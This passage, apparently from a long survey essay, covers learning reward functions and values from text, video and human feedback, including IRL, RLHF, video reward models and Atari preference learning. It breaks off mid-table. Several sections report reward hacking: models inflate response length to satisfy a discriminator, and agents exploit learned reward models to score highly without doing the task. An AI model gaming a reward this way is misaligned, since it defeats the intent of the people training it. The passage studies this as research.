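The correlations are more informative than the accuracies. A simpler model also scored 74% on *Plotto* after further training, but its correlation was only 0.06, probably because most of the plots had the same label and it nearly always predicted that one. BERT's correlation of 0.34 shows that it transferred something it had learned from the comic, though much less than Frazier and colleagues imply when they call the model a strong prior. On the comic itself, BERT beat a group of 20 people, who agreed with the magazine 82% of the time using only their own judgment, but it had been trained on hundreds of the magazine's verdicts.

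A classifier like this only labels sentences, so its outputs have to be turned into rewards before they can influence what a machine does. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) describes a way to do this. The agent gets one reward for the task and another from the story-trained classifier, so the designer can specify the task without accounting for social norms. The approach is useful, but it is not IRL, because it does not infer what Gallant wants, and the comic does not show how much he would give up to be polite.

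### What writing distorts

People write about what is worth telling, and this alone can badly mislead a program that treats stories as a sample of behaviour. Suppose the members of a household walk round a treasured rug on 99% of trips. If the detour takes 2 extra steps and β = 1, their behaviour implies a penalty of 2 + ln 99, or about 6.6, for treading on the rug. But if a crossing is 50 times as likely as a detour to be mentioned in a letter or diary, about a third of the written walks cross the rug, and the program infers a penalty of only 2.7.

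In this model, over-reporting by a factor of k lowers the inferred penalty by ln k, however much text the program reads. The program could correct for this if its observation model included the chance that somebody writes an event down. But that chance differs between a diary and a newspaper, and nobody has a record of the uneventful walks for comparison.

Omissions are just as hard to interpret. The pragmatic program in Sumers and colleagues' game did well by assuming that whatever the teacher left out didn't matter. The same assumption would fail badly with a novel, because characters rarely mention that they want to stay alive. Frazier and colleagues note that authors often leave out social norms because they expect readers to know them already. The most widely shared values may therefore be among the least often stated, and a program that learned only from explicit statements would underrate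 them.

Fiction is harder to learn from because the author, not the character, decides what happens. *Plotto* rests on the theory that "Purpose, opposed by obstacle, yields conflict", so its plots are full of forgery and false accusation. A forger's choices in such a plot may show what the story needed but little about what forgers want. Rewarding a machine for acting like the protagonist works for a story about a trip to the chemist, but in *Macbeth* it would reward murder.

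Researchers can filter the text before a program reads it, as Frazier and colleagues did. They excluded *Plotto*'s racist and misogynistic plots, and kept 900 of the 1,462 plots in all. They used only *Goofus & Gallant* strips from 1995 onwards, because ideas of good behaviour had changed so much since 1940. These decisions were sensible, but they required people who already knew which values to keep. The researchers also acknowledge that the remaining stories are American, and that other cultures would need their own labelled stories.

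Their labels for the other plots have a subtler problem. The crowdworkers who judged these plots considered whether the behaviour would be surprising in the circumstances, but running into a burning house to save a stranger is also surprising. A program trained on such labels may learn to favour usual behaviour over good behaviour. The tests also show how the models do on easy cases, because the researchers threw out plots on which the crowdworkers disagreed. This left 555 plots from *Plotto* and 445 from science fiction.

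Sarcastic praise can also mislead the sentiment program, which scores "Keep it up excellent" as +17 and "Not a good move" as −10. If a robot's owners say the first sarcastically after 60% of its wine spills and the second after the rest, the average sentiment is 0.6 × 17 − 0.4 × 10 = +6.2, so the program learns that they like spilt wine. Irony spread evenly over all comments would only shrink the weights, but it does more harm because people reserve it for bad outcomes.

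Staged approval is harder to detect because the writer wants it to look real. A paid reviewer praises the product, and a prisoner writing home from a camp praises the guards because they will read the letter. Jeon and colleagues' formula could in principle handle both cases, since the writer still chooses the sentence that is best for her, but the program would have to know about the payment or the guards. Frazier and colleagues' classifier reads one sentence at a time, so it would miss even a confession in the next sentence. A language model that reads the whole letter should detect more of these cases, if the letter contains a clue. None of these methods addresses people who sincerely say one thing and do another.

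### Writing as behaviour

Writing is also a form of behavior. The writer chooses each word, so a program can treat a text as a trajectory. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) define the state as the text so far and the action as the next *token*, a word or part of a word. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the writer adds "is", the new state is "The color of the sky is". The reward function is the only part missing from this description.

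Text is in some ways an ideal case for IRL. The choice set is the vocabulary and each action adds a token, whereas in other settings the program has to guess at both the choice set and where each action leads. But the reward that explains these choices is a reward for *writing*, which can differ from what the writer wants in real life. A novelist who spends a page on a murder wanted a murder at that point in the book, and a program that ignored this difference would wrongly infer that she wants real people to be murdered.

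In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text without inferring a reward. Sun and van der Schaar class this as behaviour cloning, which means copying the action that the demonstrator took in each state. They also class *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model then learns to imitate a smaller set of good answers, as behaviour cloning.

A reward function is nevertheless easy to extract from a model that predicts well. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the model gives to token a after text s, and define

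$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With no discounting, the return of a complete text is the sum of these logarithms, which is the logarithm of the text's probability. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula then gives every text exactly the probability that the model gave it. So this reward function explains the model's distribution over texts perfectly, but it rewards a text only for being probable. If "blue" is a hundred times as probable as "falling" after "The color of the sky is", the reward for "blue" is higher by ln 100, or about 4.6. A liar's typical lie likewise gets a higher reward than an unexpected confession.

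This is another case of partial identifiability, and an extreme one. Even if the model represents what the people in a text want, it does so within its predictions about them, and the reward above doesn't separate those wants from grammar, spelling or the conventions of detective stories.

Mistakes can also build up when a model only copies, which gives developers a practical reason to learn rewards. After a small mistake, the model has to continue from a text that no person would have written. Its training helps less there, so it may make more mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar cite a theorem in which the bound on the total number of mistakes grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the bound. A model with a reward can practise on its own texts, including their mistakes. Developers can also use the reward to pick the best of several finished answers,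 which they can't do with copying alone.

Developers usually get that reward from comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A program fits a reward to these choices using the Boltzmann formula for a choice set of two, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model on that reward. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) fits the language model to the choices without building a separate reward model. Sun and van der Schaar count both methods as IRL because both infer an objective from human feedback. The label fits in the broad sense of IRL, but the behaviour being explained is a paid person's choice between two paragraphs, which is very different evidence from the books and films Russell describes.

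### A reward made of eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, stay closer to the original idea by learning a reward from demonstrations alone. Their method, PARED, treats each complete response as one trajectory and reduces it to eight numbers. Two are another language model's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how helpful and how harmless the response is. One is the response's length, and the rest measure how strongly it belongs to each of several topics.

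As in GAIL, a discriminator then learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own responses. But here its only inputs are the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights and a constant, which a person can read. The reward for a response is log D, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the response is a demonstration.

GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, although the paper's title suggests that humans did. Wiliński and colleagues list the use of model-written demonstrations among their limitations. They used a separate discriminator for each audience to compare a demonstration with a response from the model GPT-OSS-20B. The adult discriminator ranked the demonstration higher 83% of the time, and the children's discriminator did so 91% of the time.

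Choosing among responses from the same model was harder. Wiliński and colleagues used PARED's reward to pick the best of 16 responses, then compared that response with another of the 16 chosen at random. A separate language model rated PARED's pick better 58% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers suspect that the 16 responses were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

The main experiment used the reward to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The judge compared each trained version with the original on 800 new prompts:

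| Training | Wins, adults | Wins, children | Wins, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 72% | 86% | 79% |
| PARED | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 76% | 88% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 69% | 79% | 74% |

Fine-tuning on the demonstrations worked better than PARED alone, but adding PARED afterwards gained another 7 points from the same demonstrations. With only 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning won 58% of comparisons and adding PARED raised this to 66%. The lead over DPO is less certain because the two margins of error overlap.

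The last row of the table matters most for IRL. The method there uses the same helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as PARED but weights them equally, and it made the fine-tuned model *worse*. So the demonstrations seem to have contained useful information about how to weigh the features. But the order was reversed in a repeat of the experiment with another small model, Gemma 3. PARED after fine-tuning won 62% of the time against the original model, while simply maximising the two ratings won 76%. These two results don't settle whether the weights are worth learning.

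The readable weights helped explain a failure. In one run, the researchers trained the discriminator only once. It had learned to reward longer responses, so the model's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked the model's response above a demonstration 92% of the time, but the model won only 58% of comparisons with the original model. When the researchers retrained the discriminator as the model changed, responses stayed near 648 tokens and the model won 86% of comparisons.

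Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well, with the fine-tuned model winning 84% with a fixed discriminator and 85% with a retrained one. Without fine-tuning, dropping length raised PARED's result from 72% to 85%. A person had to decide to drop length, just as people had to choose the features in older forms of IRL.

PARED's weights show how the demonstrations differ from what the model currently writes, so they are not a list of what the demonstrators value. If the model is already as polite as the demonstrator, a politeness feature would get little or no weight, however much the demonstrator cared about politeness. As with GAIL, the signal fades as the model improves. Much of the value judgement also happens before the inference starts, because another language model rates helpfulness and harmlessness.

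### What developers train on

The largest developers now start by writing down the values and traits they want a model to have, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution, and then train the model to show them. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe this practice in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They say that companies make many of the important decisions about these documents through internal philosophical discussion.

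The training draws on several kinds of evidence. RLHF uses people's comparisons of responses. In Constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons by judging responses against written principles. Character training aims to give a model chosen traits, and developers also fine-tune models on synthetic examples of the behaviour they want.

None of this is IRL in the strict sense of inferring what people want from watching what they do. RLHF comes closest, because it infers a reward from human choices, but people make those choices on request and for training. The documents work in the opposite direction, since somebody states the values first and the developer then produces behaviour to match.

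The written record still matters a great deal, because all of these models were pretrained on it. A model trained on millions of apologies, court cases and advice columns has at least been exposed to the background values that legislators take for granted, and it can probably apply "be kind" more sensibly than a program given only those two words. The record has therefore helped make written values usable, without anybody inferring a reward function from it.

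Training on a written value can still have effects that its wording doesn't suggest. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that making models more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In their own experiments, they trained four open models towards 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured how far each model's support for the other values changed. Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the values predicted them better (0.45). A developer who adds a sentence to its constitution therefore can't tell from the sentence alone which other values the training will strengthen or weaken.

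## Inferring reward from video

A video of someone walking around a rug shows details that few letters or diaries would mention, such as how fast she walked and whether she looked down. But IRL needs a list of states and actions, and a video provides only a series of images.

### What a film leaves out

A video doesn't record the actions of the person in it. It can show a drawer sliding open, but not how hard she pulled. One remedy is to let a robot try out movements, record pictures before and after each one, and train a program to guess the movement from the pictures. The program can then add guessed actions to a video. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) object in *XIRL* that such methods either don't transfer to a different body or don't benefit from videos of several bodies. Another remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state, so that learning it doesn't require the actions.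 The reward can then account for effort only if the effort is visible.

Robots also have different bodies from the people they watch, so they can't simply follow a person's movements frame by frame. To put five pens into a cup, a person will probably scoop them all up at once, whereas a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. In Zakka and colleagues' simulated sweeping task, a gripper took 2.3 times as long on average as a long stick, which can push everything in one sweep.

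Even a robot with a perfect human body would lack some of the information it needs to infer reward from video. If a person walks round a rug because she wrongly believes it is wet, the video shows a dry rug and a detour, and a program may infer that she dislikes treading on rugs. Ziebart and colleagues gave their model each taxi's destination, but a clip that ends halfway across a room doesn't show where she was going. If boxes just outside the frame block the short route, the program will also be wrong about which routes she could have taken.

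Most video methods deal with these gaps by solving an easier problem. They learn to recognise whether a task is finished, or how close it is to being finished, instead of inferring why a person acted as she did.

### Whether two clips show the same task

*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) trains a neural network, the domain-agnostic video discriminator (DVD), to tell whether two clips show the same task. The human clips come from Something-Something, a collection of about 220,000 short crowdsourced videos in 174 classes, such as closing something or pushing something from left to right. The paper uses up to 15 of these classes, plus 120 simulated robot demonstrations of each of three tasks.

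Write S(d, d′) for the network's estimated probability that clips d and d′ show the same task. If d⁺ has the same label as d, and d⁻ has a different one, training looks for the network that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log S(d, d^{+}) + \log(1 - S(d, d^{-}))\big]$$

As in GAIL, a classifier supplies the reward, but this one tells tasks apart rather than telling humans from machines. About half the training clips show robots, so the network has to match a human hand closing one drawer with a robot arm closing another.

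A person sets the robot a task by showing it one clip of somebody doing the task. A separate model predicts what the camera would record for each of many possible action sequences. DVD scores each predicted clip against the human one, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

The human clips helped a lot, but adding more classes of them did not always improve results. On simulated tasks missing from the training data, the robot succeeded 33% of the time with a network trained only on robot clips, and 55% after Chen and colleagues added nine classes of human clips. Random actions succeeded 20% of the time. On a real arm in an unfamiliar toy kitchen, six classes of human clips raised the number of successes from 5 out of 20 to 13 on a familiar task, and from 8 at best to 14 on a new one. With twelve classes, the arm succeeded only 10 times on the familiar task and 9 on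 the new one.

Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the person and the robot have the same reward function for a given task. They also note that they tested DVD only on coarse tasks and that every human clip needed a label. The labels determine which differences the network learns to ignore. Easing a drawer shut and slamming it are both labelled "closing something", so training pushes the network to score them as the same.

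### How far a scene is from its goal

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, use the same collection of clips but don't need the labels. In one version of their method, HOLD, a network looks at two frames from a clip and predicts how many frames apart they are:

$$\min_d \sum_{t,\,k} \big( d(s_t, s_{t+k}) - k \big)^2$$

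Given a picture of the goal, the network can estimate how far any scene is from it. The robot's reward at each step is a scaled negative of that distance. A second version, HOLD-C, learns a representation that places frames close together when they are close in time, and measures distance in that representation.

Alakuijala and colleagues tested HOLD on simulated robot arms, usually alongside a reward of 1 for success. With the success reward alone, an arm needed 10 times as much practice to match HOLD-C's results at pushing a puck, and more than 18 times as much at opening a drawer. For the drawer, though, the researchers also had to supply a picture of an intermediate stage.

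Without the success reward, the arm in the pushing task learned to match its position in the goal image and ignored the puck. An arm's position closely tracks how much of a clip has passed, so a network trained to predict time can rely on it too heavily. Accuracy on human video also didn't predict which networks would work, since those that ordered human frames most accurately were not the ones that trained robots best.

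In IRL terms, HOLD assumes a reward function instead of inferring one. If a person gets −1 for every step until she reaches the goal, and she acts optimally, the value of each state is minus the number of steps left, which is what HOLD estimates. This works badly if she was also avoiding something. Suppose every clip of a room shows somebody taking a 6-step detour round a rug instead of the 4-step direct route across it. Clips of other rooms may still have taught the network that the middle of a floor is only a few steps from the far door. If it estimates 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps left along the direct route, the robot's total reward for that route is −3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = −6. Its total for the detour is −5 − 4 − 3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = −15, so it crosses the rug.

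Alakuijala and colleagues count it as an advantage that a robot can find shortcuts the demonstrator didn't take. They are right about pushing a puck, but in the room with the rug, the shortcut is what people were trying to avoid.

### Progress that carries over between bodies

XIRL, the method of Zakka and colleagues, compares clips of different bodies doing the same task and learns which moments correspond. It uses a technique called temporal cycle-consistency:

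1. Pick a frame in one clip, say frame 30 of a person's clip, where the pens are halfway to the cup.
2. Find the frame in a gripper's clip that the network represents most similarly, say frame 70.
3. Starting from that frame, find the best match in the person's clip.
4. If the match is frame 34 instead of frame 30, the penalty is (34 − 30)² = 16. Adjust the network to make the penalty smaller.

(In practice each match is a weighted average of frames.) Nobody has to mark which frames correspond, and it doesn't matter that the gripper is slower. After training, the reward for a state s is

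$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^{2}$$

where φ(s) is the network's representation of the picture, g is the average representation of the clips' last frames, and κ sets the scale.

Zakka and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three simulated bodies, then used its reward to train a fourth body that was not in the training data. The new body learned the sweeping task with less practice than with other learned rewards, and in some cases with less than with the true reward for success. A simulated arm also learned to push an object using a reward learned from videos of real people. The paper reports no learning on a real robot.

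XIRL gives partial credit to a simulated arm that bumps into a drawer instead of opening it, because the arm has moved in the right direction. This helps the arm learn to open drawers, but it is the wrong reward if someone does not want the furniture scratched.

The method also needs every clip to show a success, since the last frames define the goal. If a tenth of the clips ended with a cup on the floor, the goal would shift a tenth of the way towards that outcome. A follow-up, *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024), studies how to learn rewards when some demonstrations fail.

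### Scoring clips against a description

Recent work mostly starts from vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. These models can rate how well a clip matches a written instruction, so nobody has to film an example or the desired result.

Robot recordings mostly show successes, which makes it hard to teach a model to recognise failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failed examples from successful videos by changing the instructions. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which the video partly satisfies, or to clean the pot, which it doesn't satisfy at all. They also cut successful videos short. With real failures from another collection, this gave them about 45,000 training examples, each scored from 1 to 5.

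They then tested 22 models on 2,831 clips whose scores people had checked. The larger of their own two models, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, by 0.91. The other models were those available at the end of 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The more important test is whether a robot can learn from the scores. Lee and colleagues trained a real arm on two tasks with three sources of reward, and counted successes over 20 attempts:

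| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the gap between the two models is large. Gemini's mistakes were very basic. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer shut, and a robot that learns from such scores can learn to leave the drawer shut. It also gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and full marks to one that ended with the monkey hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues had the model describe the clip in which the drawer stayed shut, it described a firm grasp and a pull, neither of which the clip clearly shows. They suspect that it filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

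Some of the errors may come from how a program obtains the score. An earlier method of this kind worked much better with Gemini than with open models. *TOPReward* (2026) suggests that the open models may understand the video but struggle to write accurate, well-formatted numbers. It instead uses the probability that the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether the clip completes the task. This method needs no extra training, but it did poorly in a later comparison in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026).

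Liang and colleagues trained their own model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. For a successful clip with T frames, the target progress at frame t is t/T, so a frame halfway through counts as half done. Failed clips have no obvious progress labels, so the model instead learns to rank a success above a failure at the same task, a clip of the right task above a clip of the wrong one, and a clip played forwards above a version that partly runs backwards.

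They measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the final scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new recordings. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and also adding real failures raised it to 0.64 (the paper's text gives 0.66). The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50 and TOPReward 0.13. Most of the improvement therefore came from the comparisons, and less came from film of real failures, which XIRL couldn't use at all.

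Robometer also did better at training a real robot arm. Its rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85% on one task, compared with 55% for RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the highest scores to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. Each group found that its own model was the best, so an independent comparison would be useful.

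Some failures are hard for any camera-based model to detect. Robometer has no direct information about how firmly a robot is gripping an object, so it may not detect a bad grip until the object falls. When tested on detecting failed attempts, it had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.81, but it scored only 0.58 on folding a towel. Liang and colleagues also say they have not trained it to predict safety-critical states.

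The newest work still concentrates on task progress. *SOLE-R1* (2026) proposes using reasoning about video as a robot's only source of reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys progress reward models, and *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) presents a benchmark for attempts that go wrong and then recover.

### From finished tasks to values

A high score from one of these models isn't evidence that anybody wanted the task done. If a person showed DVD a clip of a pickpocket, it would give its highest scores to the actions that looked most like picking pockets. A vision-language model could reasonably give 5 out of 5 to a robot that followed the instruction "take the wallet from his coat". Somebody else has to decide whether to give that instruction, and Russell wanted machines to learn about that decision from film.

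Even when everybody wants the task done, the score leaves out much of what they care about. RoboReward's scoring rules depend only on the final state, and the instructions for checking its labels included ignoring objects that the task didn't need. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to close a drawer could therefore get full marks. Liang and colleagues' "preferences" are comparisons that a program generates by ranking success above failure, without asking anybody what they prefer. Their progress labels measure only time, so if somebody stops halfway through a task to let a child pass, the wait counts as progress like any other part of the clip.

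An IRL program would learn whether somebody cares about closing a drawer quietly by comparing what she did with what she could have done. Suppose easing the drawer shut takes 3 seconds, slamming it takes 1, and each second reduces her reward by 1. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and eases it shut 90% of the time, then closing it gently must be worth 2 + ln 9, about 4.2, to her. RoboReward's rules would give videos of both a 5, because the drawer ends up shut either way. HOLD's reward would be higher for slamming it, because that is quicker.

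Video reward models could still help, because they can supply what Jeon and colleagues call the grounding for a sentence or a clip. A model that could reliably distinguish "eases the drawer shut" from "slams the drawer" could be used to count how often people do each in a large archive. Maximum-entropy IRL needs counts of this kind. It also requires information about what else each person could have done, so the film has to show more of the scene than the drawer.

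### Faces and protests

People's reactions are more direct evidence of whether they minded what an agent did. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people's faces as they watched an agent do a task imperfectly, then trained a neural network to relate their expressions to events in the task. The network could infer which events had higher rewards from recorded faces, and improve the agent's behaviour using live ones. It could also evaluate a robot handling objects, a task it had not been trained on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses facial expressions, within an existing framework for training agents through human feedback.

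Learning from onlookers' reactions is much closer to learning values than scoring a closed drawer is, but this work is still far from using existing footage. Cui and colleagues' participants all watched a prescribed task, so the researchers knew what was happening when someone frowned. Two studies of this kind are weak evidence that a program could learn from the faces, arguments and protests in ordinary film. DVD, HOLD, XIRL, RoboReward and Robometer do not use onlookers' reactions.

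Ordinary film would be harder for three reasons. A wince two seconds after a guest steps on the rug may be a reaction to the rug or to something the guest said. An actor winces because the script calls for it, so the wince is at best evidence about the character. As with the muddy shoes, a ranking of events doesn't show how much worse one is than another.

The camera also misses many reactions. Suppose a host who minds about the rug winces 60% of the time when someone crosses it, and one who doesn't mind winces 10% of the time for other reasons. Seeing a wince multiplies the odds that the host minds by six, and seeing a calm face multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. But if the host's face is in the frame only half the time, a clip with no visible wince should multiply the odds by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. If the odds start even, ten such clips reduce them to about 1 to 21. A program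 that treated every unseen face as calm would put them at about 1 to 3,300.

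## Experiments that combine sources

In theory, a person's actions, reactions and words together are better evidence of their values than any one of them alone. Researchers have tested this on computer games and robot arms, usually with two sources at a time. Combining sources often helped, but some of the largest gains came from easier training rather than a more accurate reward function.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

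Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained a program to play nine video games without access to the score. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the program's own play, and the researchers used the Boltzmann formula to fit a neural network reward model to the answers. In most runs the annotator was another program, which chose the clip that had earned more points. The longest runs used 6,800 comparisons.

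Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation of the expert in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games it did so even with the fewest comparisons. Adding demonstrations to comparisons had more varied effects. It helped a great deal in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q\*bert, demonstrations raised the score with 6,800 comparisons from about 5,800 to 14,000. In Enduro, they lowered it from 1,600 to 1,200. The program was imitating an expert who averaged only 641 in that game.

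The amount of data doesn't explain these gains. At the paper's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours, while the Montezuma's Revenge demonstrations took about 20 minutes. The agent also did better at Q\*bert with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone, and this took roughly a third of the human time. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

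A better reward function isn't the main explanation either, because in the basic version of the method, the network that learned the reward never received the demonstrations. The program imitated the demonstrations before it started to play and throughout its training, which took it to parts of the game it would hardly ever have reached by trying things at random. This gave the annotator more interesting clips to compare.

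Another version did use the demonstrations as evidence about reward, by automatically ranking the expert's clips above the program's early clips. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore. It hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the effective strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

The learned rewards were also less reliable than the scores suggest. Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward model from a successful run and trained a new program on it, with no further comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new program did much worse, because it found behaviour that scored highly under the reward model but not in the game. In the main experiment, the annotator could correct these errors in the reward model as they appeared. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the training process works with continual supervision, but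 weaker evidence that the learned reward function could be used elsewhere, as Russell hoped.

### Choosing which question to ask

Steering a robot arm is slow, so each piece of feedback matters more. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a person first gives one or more demonstrations. The robot uses these to form a rough probability distribution over the reward weights, then refines it by showing the person pairs of trajectories and having them choose the better one in each pair.

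An earlier rule for choosing the pair was to ask the question whose answer the robot was least able to predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this rule, no question beats showing the same trajectory twice. The robot can't predict the answer to that one at all, but only because the person has to guess. Their own rule subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew her reward function:

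$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\big]$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for an answer that is certain. The difference, I, is the *information gain*.

We can apply the rule to hypotheses A (a rug tile has a penalty of 3) and C (the view from the window is worth 3), starting with equal probabilities:

| Question | Chance she picks the second option under A | Under C | Information gain |
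|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Crossing or detour, in the room with the window | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 bits |
| One step onto the rug, or one onto bare floor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |
| Crossing or detour, in the room without a window | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.30 bits |

The best question gives less than a third of a bit because she makes mistakes. Questions also take her time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information each one gives, and prove that the robot should stop when no question gives more information than its penalty. If the penalty were 0.25 bits per question, only the last question here would be worth asking.

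Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and twelve answered questions about a task with a real robot arm. Each of the two rules for choosing questions supplied half of them, in random order. People rated the questions from the new information-gain rule significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour.

To find out what demonstrations add, Bıyık and colleagues used simulated people whose true weights they knew, so they could measure the accuracy of the inferred reward directly, whereas the Atari experiments mostly measured game scores. With one demonstration and 10 questions, the robot learned the weights as accurately as with 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 with a simulated arm. One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. With the arm, three demonstrations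 gave worse results than one, which they attribute to the demonstrations' lower quality.

They also ran a study with 15 people and a real robot arm. Each person taught the arm to reach a goal twice, once with five demonstrations and ordinary Bayesian IRL, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated person would teach about equally well either way. Participants thought the arm did the task better after the second method, and preferred that method for future use. They did not find it significantly easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to come up with each question.

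Much of the difference came from flaws in the demonstrations. People struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and the reward inferred from five such attempts often put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. When the researchers moved the obstacle closer to the robot, some of the arms trained on demonstrations alone didn't reach for the goal. This is good evidence that the combination produced a better reward than demonstrations alone. But the researchers didn't train the arm with questions alone, so the improvement may have come almost entirely from the questions.

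Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions provides at least as much information as the reverse order. The person gives the same demonstrations either way, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing them. The theorem assumes that the robot will get both, so a designer can't use it to decide whether a demonstration is worth asking for.

### How far to trust each source

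That depends on how well the person can demonstrate. In the room without a window, one detour favours A over C by about six to one if β is 1. If she is steering a robot with awkward controls and her β is really 0.1, the correct odds are only about 1.2 to 1. A program that assumes β is 1 will treat her slips as strong evidence.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fit a separate β for each kind of feedback. They give the person a known reward function, ask her to act on it, and choose the β that makes her responses most probable. Suppose they tell her to act as if a rug tile has a penalty of 3, and she takes the detour in the second room on 55% of tries. The detour is better by 1, so β is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

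In simulated grids, the program used 20 pieces of calibration feedback to infer rewards almost as well as if it knew the true β. Fixing β at 1 gave much worse results when the simulated person was unreliable. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a program with too low a β just stays uncertain for longer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to guess low if they can't measure β.

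Which source is worth asking for also depends on β. When simulated people were equally reliable at every type of feedback, demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, and comparisons gave the most when it was low. A demonstration from a very unreliable person is close to a random pick from thousands of paths, most of which reveal little, whereas a comparison lets the program choose two informative paths to show the person.

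In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A program that assumed 1 for both did poorly mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable source, but β was below 1 for every source. There, a program that assumed 1 did poorly because it misinterpreted the answers.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstration controls hard to handle. Fitting β made inference from demonstrations more accurate and inference from comparisons no worse. It helped most when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The baseline used the same sources with β fixed at 1, so the study shows the benefit of weighing sources properly but not whether having more than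 one source helps.

This calibration needs a cooperative person who can temporarily adopt a made-up reward function, so it isn't possible for the people in an old film or the author of a diary.

### Half of each

If a program gets demonstrations on top of all its comparisons, any improvement may come from having more data rather than from combining the two sources. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid this problem by splitting a fixed budget. They first found how many comparisons, or how many demonstrations, gave moderately good results alone, then used half of each number in the mixture. All the feedback was simulated, and they repeated each experiment 16 times.

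Their method, LEOPARD, fits a reward that ranks good demonstrations above the program's own behaviour, and failed ones below it. It can also use a ranking of the demonstrations themselves. These are the final scores in four tasks, with standard errors (higher is better):

| Feedback | Half Cheetah (running) | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant (walking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
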